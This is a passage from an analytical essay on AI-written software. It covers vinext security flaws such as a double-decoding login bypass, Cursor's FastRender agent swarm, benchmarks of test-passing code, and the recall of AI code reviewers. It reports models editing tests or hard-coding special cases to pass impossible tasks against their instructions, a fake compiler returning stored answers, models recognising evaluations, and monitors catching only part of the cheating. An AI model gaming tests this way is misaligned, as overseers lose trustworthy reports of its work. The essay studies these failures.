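| 4 | Alice's request continues and reads the cookie | Bob's |

Alice now sees Bob's page. The tests missed this because they sent one request at a time, and the shared record is always right in that case. Pedhapati and Jaiswal showed the fault by sending 20 pairs of requests at the same time.

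vinext could save the response to a request and reuse it for later requests with the same address, method and content, even if the header that identifies the user was different. It could therefore send the first user's profile to everyone who requested their own in the next minute. Next.js avoids this with a rule that grew out of incidents in production. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, the rule is in neither the Next.js documentation nor its tests, so only someone who had read the source code or knew its history could have copied it.

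**A login check that saw a different address.** Web addresses can contain codes for characters. `%61` stands for the letter a, and `%25` for the percent sign. vinext decoded each address twice, and the login check ran in between:

| Stage | Address | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrives | `/%2561dmin` | |
| After the first decoding | `/%61dmin` | The login check looks for `/admin`, finds no match and lets the request through |
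| After the second decoding | `/admin` | The server sends the protected page |

The code at each stage of vinext was correct by itself, but the stages did not all use the same version of the address. Next.js decodes the address once and passes the result to every stage, so its developers had little reason to test whether the login check and the page router use the same one. vinext needed that test because its five entry points process requests separately.

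A test suite written for one implementation usually has gaps of this kind, and Bun's did too. The gaps are likely to matter more for vinext, which has a new design, than for Bun, where Sumner deliberately kept the structure of the Zig code.

Pedhapati and Jaiswal argue that functional tests miss vulnerabilities because nobody thought to test for them. This explains some of their findings better than others. By default, vinext skipped the login check for every address beginning with `/api`, where programs fetch data, while Next.js checks those addresses too. A single request without a login would have revealed this ordinary difference in behaviour.

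Cloudflare also had the original program, so it could have sent the same unusual requests to a Next.js site and a vinext site and compared the responses. Faulkner mentions checking vinext against a Next.js demonstration app but doesn't describe a systematic comparison.

A reviewer who starts from possible attacks asks what must never happen, such as a visitor getting a protected page without logging in. The reviewer can often turn the answer into an automatic test that needs no expected output. Each of the five letters in "admin" can appear plainly, encoded once or encoded twice, so the address has 3⁵ = 243 spellings, including `/%2561dmin`. A short script can request all of them without logging in and fail if any request returns the page.

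Faulkner does not say whether anyone told vinext's review agents to look for attacks. The choice of model may also matter. In Hacktron's own comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro found everything the other models found, while the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 missed a lot.

Hacktron had an interest in finding many holes, and so did Vercel, the company behind Next.js. Vercel's security team independently reported some of the same ones. But the demonstrations are specific enough for anyone to repeat. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that Cloudflare fixed the issues, but that they never got a reply to their reports on GitHub or on HackerOne, a service for reporting security holes.

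### FastRender: a million lines from hundreds of agents

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built a web browser called FastRender, mainly to find out how many agents can usefully work on one program. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines in 1,000 files, which makes FastRender about as large as the Bun port. Lin also reports that they used trillions of tokens in all, compared with about 79 billion for Bun.

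Press coverage emphasised the lack of human involvement. The headline of *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026) describes the agents as having "no human help". Lin, however, describes a lot of human work on the system that directed the agents, including extensive experiments with the prompts.

At first the agents were equals and claimed tasks in a shared file, which only one agent could change at a time. Some kept the file locked for too long, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. A version without locks was more reliable, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin finally gave the agents separate roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

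An earlier version also had an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes. Lin removed it because it slowed the work more than it helped, and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves. But two changes can merge without a conflict and still not work together. If one worker renames a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file, git merges both changes and the program no longer compiles.

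Lin does not describe a rule requiring the browser to compile and pass tests before a worker could add a change. Such a rule matters more as the number of workers grows. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking the build and nobody repairs it, the build has a 63% chance of being broken after 100 changes. The other workers then have trouble telling their own mistakes from those of others.

Checking each change separately would slow the agents down, which may be why the integrator became a bottleneck. If a build with tests takes five minutes, one server can check 288 changes a day, but 200 workers that each finish one change an hour would produce 4,800 a day. Checking those in groups of 20 would take 240 builds, plus more to find the faulty change whenever a group fails.

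Cursor could also have kept a second branch and updated it only to versions that compiled and passed the tests. A broken build would then have delayed that branch without stopping the workers, and anyone trying the browser would have had a working version.

Lin's article shows a screenshot of the browser but no test results. A commenter on Hacker News complained that Cursor had not discussed how it tested the browser, and asked whether it had used the Web Platform Tests, the conformance suite that Ladybird uses. A score on that suite would have been far more informative than the number of lines of code.

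Willison got FastRender to run. The notes reprinted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describe a garbled name on the tab and a Google home page that looked mostly right, except that the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated next to one of them. This is impressive for a week's work, but a build that compiles and never crashes could still have all of these faults.

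Many of the Web Platform Tests address this by comparing two pages. One uses the feature under test, and the other produces the same picture by simpler means. The test fails if the two look different in a browser, so nobody has to store a correct picture for every browser and screen. A developer could make such a pair for a button like Google's.

People also disputed how much of the browser the agents had written. Lin called it a browser built from scratch, but a commenter on Hacker News found that it used existing libraries for some central tasks, including html5ever, which reads a page's HTML, and Taffy, which works out the positions of elements in certain layouts. Using them was sensible because other projects had already tested them, but it means that some of what FastRender displayed correctly was due to older, human-written code.

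*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), published on 23 January, includes a 47-minute recorded conversation in which Lin answered questions about the project. Lin's earlier article described the system for coordinating agents as "nowhere near optimal" and reported that agents sometimes ran for far too long and needed regular fresh starts.

Cursor was more cautious with its own product. In another experiment, agents replaced the library behind its code editor's user interface, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000 in just over three weeks. The change passed Cursor's continuous integration checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review.

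A few days after the interview, Willison described another browser experiment, in which one engineer built a solid basic renderer with one agent in three days. It had 20,000 lines, a fiftieth of FastRender's total, though the two programs may not have had the same features. One person could read that much code in about 50 hours.

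## Experiments on whether code that passes its tests is acceptable

The Next.js rebuild passed its tests but could still show one user's data to another. To measure how often passing code is unacceptable, researchers need many changes, not just one, along with a fixed set of tests and someone to judge the results.

Code that passes its tests can still be unacceptable, either because it has faults the tests don't check, such as poor documentation or a bug in an untested case, or because the AI made the tests pass without doing the task. These two problems need different experiments.

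### Passing changes that maintainers reject

An early result from August 2025 comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours each on average. Claude could not see the tests those developers had written for their solutions. Its code passed all of these tests in 38% of runs.

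METR's staff then examined 15 of the changes and found that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a mistake in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a passing change, about a third of the time it took to write one by hand.

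Four changes are too few to estimate a rate. Even if half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. The judges also weren't the people who run the two projects.

METR (2026) improved on both points. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest judged 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for errors. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

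The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted in 34% of tasks would get 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing changes.

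Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions. In others, the change broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The models had a single attempt, which puts them at a disadvantage because human developers usually revise their work after comments. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favors the models.

In both studies the tests were hidden from the models, so the models could not have tailored their code to them. Held-out tests therefore don't ensure that passing code is acceptable, because they don't check whether the next programmer will understand it.

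### Newer models and stricter requirements

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025. More recent results come from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks and listed what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any blocking requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many requirements it meets, weighted by importance.

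One task asked for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that all of a program's warnings should go through. Claude Opus 4.8 handled longer warnings like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line of the warning\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both lines currently go to the same place, so a test that checks the output will pass. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file. The maintainer required a fix before merging. Other maintainers might have accepted the code as it was, which is a problem for any measure based on maintainers' judgement.

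The benchmark also checks the AI's own tests by running them on the old code, where they have to fail. Bun's team used the same check for its later robustness fixes.

In October 2026 a harder version followed, with larger changes and more blocking requirements. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Previous version (1.1) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
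| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

These scores are not the shares of solutions that a maintainer would merge. No solution can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts must have met every blocking requirement, and the true share is probably higher. A zero can also mean that the code didn't work, so the scores can't be compared with METR's 24 points.

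Some of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For example, if a task describes a bug in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same bug, the AI should fix both. Bun's port had this kind of failure when a repair covered three related methods but not `handle_reading`.

Scores on these benchmarks rise quickly. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Cognition, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest tasks of the original version, compared with about 10% for the Opus model before it. METR's figure of one half is therefore probably out of date for the best models, but the October scores show that the problem remains.

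### What a gap of 20 points means

Suppose the company with the date parser has 200 tests for it. Before an AI starts work, someone picks 50 of them at random and holds them out. The AI works with the other 150 until they all pass, and then the company runs the 50:

Visible tests: 150 of 150 = 100%

Held-out tests: 40 of 50 = 80%

Gap: 100% − 80% = 20 percentage points

The 80% pass rate on the held-out tests estimates how often the parser would pass more tests of the same kind. With 50 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The 20-point gap between the visible and held-out results estimates how far the visible result overstates that rate. One bad rule could cause all ten failures, so the gap doesn't mean that a fifth of the code is wrong. Users' dates may also differ from those in the tests, so the parser won't necessarily fail one user in five.

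The gap also doesn't show that the AI cheated. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not evidence of cheating by itself. A visible test might require the parser to read 5/6/71 as a date in 1971. Three quite different parsers could pass it and then fail a held-out test:

| Parser | Held-out test that fails |
|---|---|
| Has a special case for the year 71 | 5/6/84 should give 1984 |
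| Has a general rule that starts at 70 instead of 69 | 5/6/69 should give 1969 |
| Is correct, but words an error message differently | 30/2/26 should give one exact message |

In the last case the test is at fault. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests are often too strict because their authors wrote them to check one particular solution. METR had its maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Interpreting a gap requires looking at the failures.

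### The gap in larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programs that agents wrote from scratch. The reference versions range from a 1,500-line data parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agents used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models. The agents could see tests of single features, but the held-out tests combined features that the specification already required.

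Nearly all the agents got close to 100% on the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. The task had only 11 held-out tests, so the 35% is a rough figure.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, and some small programs had features that were hard to combine.

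Showing the agents more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for a C compiler rose by 25 points. The extra tests helped where an agent could write the missing code but previously had no reason to, and did not help where the combination of features was too difficult for it.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores "reward hacking", although they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The worst was a fake C compiler that returned stored answers to the visible tests instead of compiling code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The program managing the agent's attempts kept the fake compiler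 because it compared only visible scores, so the failure was due as much to the selection rule as to the agent.

**Carlini's compiler.** Zhao and colleagues also tested the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote. It passed 97.8% of their visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. The 14.5-point difference arises because the two sets test different things. It can't come from fitting the code to the visible tests, because nobody had developed the compiler against them. Almost all the failures were invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two.

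The 83.3% pass rate also overstates how well the compiler does on new tests, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from GCC's torture suite, which Carlini's agents had used during development. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only 99 of the other 149, or 66%. The torture tests check that valid programs give the right result, but not that a compiler rejects invalid ones. Carlini already had GCC on the machine, so giving both compilers some invalid programs would have exposed the fault.

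### Tests that contradict the specification

A gap can have innocent causes, so measuring deliberate test-passing requires a different kind of experiment. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written specification. For the date parser, the specification might define the year 71 as 1971 while a changed test expects 2071. The AI's instructions were to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A correct solution fails such a test, so every pass means that the AI broke its instructions.

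GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected value in the tests was wrong. When two checks contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Models passed such faulty tests much less often on short, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one wrong value. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from all others.

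These rates show how often the models passed when the only way to pass was forbidden. They don't estimate how often an AI cheats in ordinary work, where most tests agree with the specification. Some passes may be misunderstandings, since an AI can take a test as a correction to an unclear specification, but a misunderstanding doesn't explain how a model could satisfy two contradictory checks.

All of these models are from 2025. A 2026 benchmark by Thaman, cited by Zhao and colleagues, confirms that the behaviour depends on training. In it, reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards results, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Results from repeating the impossible tasks on current models would be harder to interpret. A November 2026 summary in METR's *Notes* reports that recent models can increasingly distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability,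 often because a task looks like a trap. A low rate of exploits might mean only that the model recognised the experiment.

An AI can also find an existing solution instead of writing its own. In its 2025 study, METR excluded several runs in which Claude had found the human developer's solution on GitHub. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark gives such runs a score of zero.

### Defences and their measured effect

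Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to make agents pass fewer impossible tasks:

| Defence | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to stop and call a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Strict instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| One submission instead of up to ten | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |

An agent could stop by submitting a fixed phrase that asked for human help, which ended its run. Otherwise, it had to continue and kept receiving reports of failed tests. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

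Strict instructions worked well on short problems but far less well on larger ones. Under the strictest wording, GPT-5 still passed 54% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks and Opus 4.1 passed 50%. When Zhong and colleagues loosened the instructions, these rates rose only to 66% and 55%.

Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had less information about their mistakes. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on ordinary tasks. This worked well against Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it can't stop an agent from writing special cases for the tests. A project can avoid much of the trade-off by letting agents read most of the tests and holding out the rest for a final check.

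Asking an agent to look for signs of cheating in its own work is less dependable. In an earlier experiment that Zhao and colleagues include with *SpecBench*, agents tried to make programs faster. When the agents reviewed their progress after each apparent improvement, the share of false improvements fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on code for graphics processors, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a different set of problems. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, separate AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the larger tasks.

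### From small tasks to a million-line port

In METR's 2026 study, the human-written solutions changed 17 lines on average. The largest program in *SpecBench* is about a ninth the size of Bun's diff. Extending the trend to a diff of that size would be guesswork, since some gaps had already reached the maximum of 100 points.

The test suites differ even more than the programs. The operating system kernel in *SpecBench* had 36 visible tests, or one for every 3,000 lines of the reference version. Bun had about 60,000 tests for 780,000 lines of Rust, or one for every 13 lines. Many of Bun's tests also combine features, such as the one that runs a Next.js server. The gap for Bun was therefore probably much smaller than for the large programs in *SpecBench*, but nobody measured it.

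A port's developers can measure the gap more easily than anyone else because they have the original program. After the agents finish, they can use differential testing to create new tests that the agents can't have seen, without having withheld any of the project's existing tests. If the port is meant to behave identically to the original, it is also harder to argue that a failed test was too strict.

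METR's findings about code quality apply less to a literal port, because its structure comes from code the maintainers already accepted. The maintainers may still dislike a translation that doesn't look like normal Rust. The findings apply more directly to new software such as OpenAI's internal product, where agents make thousands of small changes and minor faults can accumulate.

Bun's test of nested TOML tables closely resembles the impossible tasks. The Rust parser failed the test because it read all the tables correctly. An agent could have passed by adding an artificial limit to the parser, but the right fix was to change the test. An agent with read-only tests could not have done that by itself, so if a port makes its tests read-only, agents also need a way to report tests that look wrong.

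Someone then has to deal with the reports. At the merge, Bun's code still contained more than 3,000 of Claude's TODO(port) comments.

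## Studies of how well AI reviewers find faults

In METR's experiments, people judged whether code that passed tests was good enough to merge. At Bun, separate instances of Claude did most of the reviewing, and nobody measured how many faults they missed. GitHub and other companies have published such measurements for their own AI reviewers, mostly on changes of ordinary size.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

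Recall is the share of real faults that a reviewer reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and the rest are false alarms. A reviewer that flags every line has perfect recall but is useless, because most of its reports are false alarms.

*깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) retells an example GitHub uses to illustrate the trade-off. Three AI reviewers look at a change to code that caches product data. All three report that the code gives the expiry time in seconds where the cache expects milliseconds. Two report that renaming a product leaves the old name in the cache. One reports that a request for a missing product crashes the server, but this is a false alarm because a file outside the change already handles that case.

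GitHub can filter such reports by voting, so that it only publishes those that enough reviewers made:

| Votes needed | Reports published | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 50% |

Two votes is the right threshold here, but the best threshold varies from change to change and nobody knows it beforehand. GitHub's more expensive method has another AI reviewer check each report. That reviewer can open the file that handles missing products, drop the false alarm and keep both real bugs.

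Precision is fairly easy to measure, since someone can check every report. Measuring recall requires a list of all the faults in the code, including those that no reviewer reported. Benchmarks list only known faults, so missing a fault that nobody has noticed doesn't lower a reviewer's score, and measured recall is probably too high.

### Figures from companies that sell reviewers

In October 2026, *ReviewBench* (GitHub, 2026) announced a benchmark of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. GitHub sells an AI reviewer as part of Copilot. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs for $3 per review, while the best arrangement with only one of the models caught 61.3%.

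GitHub used the benchmark and live experiments to design three levels of service:

| Level | AI reviewers | Estimated recall | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4, filtered by voting | 57% | about 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3, plus one that checks reports | 61% | about 4 minutes | $1.18 |
| Max | 8, plus one that checks reports | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Balanced had the highest precision, 75%. On changes containing 100 real issues, Balanced would publish about 81 comments, of which 61 would be right and 20 would be false alarms, and it would miss the other 39 issues. Max would miss 33 issues and Lite 43, but Max costs about 42 times as much as Lite. The comparison is rough because GitHub tried Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including some from outside GitHub and Microsoft, but tried Max only on 30,000 reviews inside the two companies.

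These figures don't separate large changes from small ones, and Copilot's reviewer could not review very large pull requests until GitHub (2026) extended it in August. Cost would not rule out using it on a port. Bun's diff could be split into about 1,500 pieces of 670 lines, the average size of a pull request in OpenAI's project. At Max's median cost, reviewing them all would cost about $12,000, or 7% of the port's cost. But splitting the diff makes some faults harder to see. If two files free the same memory, each can look correct to a reviewer that has only one of them.

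Other vendors are sceptical of benchmarks like these. Harloff (2026), co-founder of the security company Dam Secure, points out in *Your AI code reviewer may have already seen the answers* that security benchmarks often use deliberately vulnerable programs that have been public for years, so models have probably seen them in training. A private test with unseen bugs found recall as low as 32.5%. Dam Secure gains if buyers distrust the usual scores, but the concern is reasonable and may also apply to ReviewBench, since its changes come from public projects.

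The title of DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* describes another problem. DeepSource, itself a vendor, tried to build a list of true faults from old reviews and bug fixes, but found that reviewers disagreed too much about what counts as a fault. *AI code review benchmarks*, by Qodo, another vendor, adds that the tests by Greptile, Augment and Martian all go back to the same 50 pull requests, so similar results on those tests are not independent confirmation.

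Anthropic's figures for its own review process measure the results of review rather than recall. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. Agents search every pull request for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate security review can block the merge. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team later reverted fell by more than 40%.

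If the number of changes exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted 20% more changes in total than before. The lower rate is still a good sign, although it leaves out any faulty changes that the team repaired with a new change instead of reverting. The figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from AI review, since the process includes tests, builds and a classifier that sorts changes by risk.

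### Why a second reviewer adds less than it seems

GitHub's case for using several reviewers starts from a simple calculation. If one reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a fault, two independent reviewers have an 84% chance that at least one of them catches it, and three have a 94% chance. But reviewers are rarely independent. If each catches a fault with probability r, the chance that both miss it is:

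(1 − r)² + c · r(1 − r)

Here c is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second is the extra chance that they fail together. For r = 0.6:

| Correlation c | Both miss | At least one catches it | Gain from the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 24 points |
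| 0.25 | 22% | 78% | 18 points |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 12 points |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | none |

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they don't communicate, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each reviewer catches them 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches them 30% of the time. Average recall is still 60%. Two reviewers both miss 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. Three reviewers together catch 83% of the faults, compared with 94% if their misses were independent.

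GitHub's results fall far short of what independent reviewers would achieve. Eight independent reviewers that each catch 60% of faults would together miss fewer than one in 1,000, but Max, which has eight reviewers, is estimated to miss a third. Eight independent reviewers would miss that many if each caught only about 13%. Some of the shortfall may come from the reviewer that checks the reports, if it throws out correct ones. 송 reports that repeating the same reviewer adds less and less from the third run on, because every model has some bugs it rarely catches however often it runs.

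Correlated misses also lead to underestimates of how many faults remain when the estimate is based on the overlap between two reviewers' findings. Suppose a change has 100 faults and two AI reviewers each find 60. If their misses are independent, they will on average find 36 of the same faults, so the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. They have found 84 different faults, which leaves an estimated 16. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will on average find 48 of the same faults, and the estimated total falls to 60 × 60 / 48 = 75. They have found 72 different faults, so their close agreement would lead a team to estimate that only three remain when there are actually 28.

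### Evidence that mistakes go together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. The method is most useful if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested for this independence in an experiment that they first presented in July 1985 and describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

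Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of a program, written independently at two universities, and ran them on a million tests. Individually the versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. For example, if two versions each failed one test in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail on only about one test in a million.

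Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work, and that it had examined only whether versions fail independently. Their result means that keeping authors apart is not enough to make their mistakes independent, and two instances of Claude have much more in common than two programmers at different universities. Extra versions can still be useful, since the table above shows a gain even at a correlation of 0.5.

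Choosing models from different companies is of limited help because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers on several data sets, the largest with 349 models. Models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from Writer, companies with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both models got wrong.

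These results come from general questions, not code reviews, but they suggest that better models alone won't solve the problem. A stronger reviewer catches more faults, but other strong reviewers may miss the same faults it does.

Shared mistakes are especially harmful when models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

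Code review has an advantage over a law exam because a team can often check a single reviewer's report, for example by writing a test that fails. The team can then accept a correct report of a fault that every other reviewer missed. Checking can take longer than searching, though. Pogorelec describes a study of networking software by the security company Forescout, in which AI models reported 312 distinct possible vulnerabilities and researchers confirmed 99. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80, or 15 minutes per report. At that rate, if a million-line port produced 10,000 reports, checking them would take about as long as reading the whole Bun diff.

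A small set of results from daily work supports using a second model. In paddo's logs, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. Another run of Claude might have found some of the same bugs, but the logs don't include that comparison. GitHub's experiment is a fairer test because it held the budget constant, and it found a gain of 4.9 percentage points from mixing models. That figure could be slightly too high, since GitHub used the same benchmark to pick the best arrangement and to measure the gain. Ladybird's use of different models for review was probably sensible, but GitHub's result suggests only a modest benefit.

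Human reviewers may bring more variety. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper:

| Pair of reviewers | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% |
| A human and an AI | 5.1% |
| Two AIs | 20.9% |

When the AI reviewers raised a point that no human had raised, it was correct 81.8% of the time. But a second AI repeated the first AI's points far more often than a human did. Code faults are more clear-cut than criticisms of a scientific paper, so human reviewers probably overlap more on code. If the pattern still holds there, an AI and a person would find more faults together than two AIs with the same individual recall.

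### Agents that leave the checking to others

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and Matthews, 2026) found that teams of agents behaved less safely than single agents. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to check for failures of the system as a whole, and when a problem appeared, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

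Having the agents criticise each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Appointing a safety lead responsible for the safety of the whole system did help, as did having a coordinating agent publish a document with the safety requirements. More capable models did not consistently have a smaller gap. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

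This study measured safe behaviour, not recall, so it doesn't show that adversarial review fails to find bugs. Mutual criticism also differs from Bun's arrangement, where reviewers wrote no code of their own. GitHub's reviewers work independently, so they have little opportunity to leave a problem to a colleague.

Srinivasan and Matthews' result is more relevant to faults in how the parts of a large change work together. If 100 reviewers each get one folder, they can all do their jobs well while nobody checks whether the code in different folders is consistent about which code frees an object. The result suggests assigning that check to one named agent instead of adding it to every reviewer's instructions.

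### Agents' pull requests in real projects

Benchmarks can't show what happens when busy maintainers receive AI-written changes. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied 9,799 pull requests by five coding agents in open-source GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 6,179 and rejected 3,620. Two people independently read each of 717 cases to work out the reasons.

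Only 126 of the 353 rejections in this sample (35.7%) were for clear failures by the agent, such as failing tests or a change that a reviewer said did not work. Another 110 were for workflow reasons, such as a duplicate or superseded change. The remaining 117 had no visible reason. If the sample is representative, maintainers rejected about 13% of all the pull requests because of a clear failure. Automatic tests had already exposed some of those failures, so reviewers did not find all of them by reading the code.

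Of the 364 merged changes in the sample, 288 were merged with no visible round of feedback and no correction by a reviewer, including 165 of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. The pull request records don't show whether the changes were good or the reviewers barely looked. When reviewers did step in, they usually dealt with missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions rather than the core function of the code. Bacchelli and Bird found much the same about human-written code at Microsoft in 2013.

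(Peralta and colleagues are not entirely consistent about their data. They excluded pull requests without any human comments, but describe many of the unexplained rejections as closed without comment.)

AI-written changes also add to the amount of code people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), named for this problem, is a long-term study of one company's "2x mandate", an order to double output. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 78% of developers thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, 4% thought it had made it worse, and 68% found that they reviewed faster. But the survey does not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by the growing volume of code. A correlation in a survey can't settle this, because the people with the most code to review may also use AI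 most often.

### Whether a person should review every change

Monperrus argues that human review should no longer be mandatory for routine changes. In this argument, human review of AI-written code provides little assurance because the code looks plausible, the tests pass and proper scrutiny takes too much effort, so reviewers approve changes without properly checking them. Reviewers also read each change less carefully as agents write more code and the review queue grows. Monperrus proposes that a second agent review the code, while a person sees a summary and steps in when the agents are unsure or the risk is high.

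The 288 merges without visible feedback fit this description, although they don't prove it. Some of Monperrus's other claims are weaker. Monperrus cites Sadowski and colleagues for the claim that developers spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, but the average they report, 3.2 hours a week, is 8% of a 40-hour week. Monperrus also calls agent reviews instantaneous and deterministic, but GitHub's take between four and twelve minutes, and separate runs of the same model can find different bugs, which is one reason GitHub runs several.

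Monperrus presents no new experiment and calls for a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers on changes with known faults. Without one, Monperrus writes, claims that either is better rest on indirect evidence. This includes the paper's own claim that human review is no longer worthwhile.

GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* takes the other side, arguing that developers will always make the final decision to merge. When GitHub introduced pull requests in 2008, the merge button stayed inactive until another developer had approved the change. In GitHub's view, this built accountability into software development and let projects grow beyond what people could settle in hallway conversations or by e-mail. The position suits GitHub's business, since it sells both the platform where people approve changes and an AI that reviews them. But Kling, who sells neither, also insists on human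 responsibility at Ladybird.

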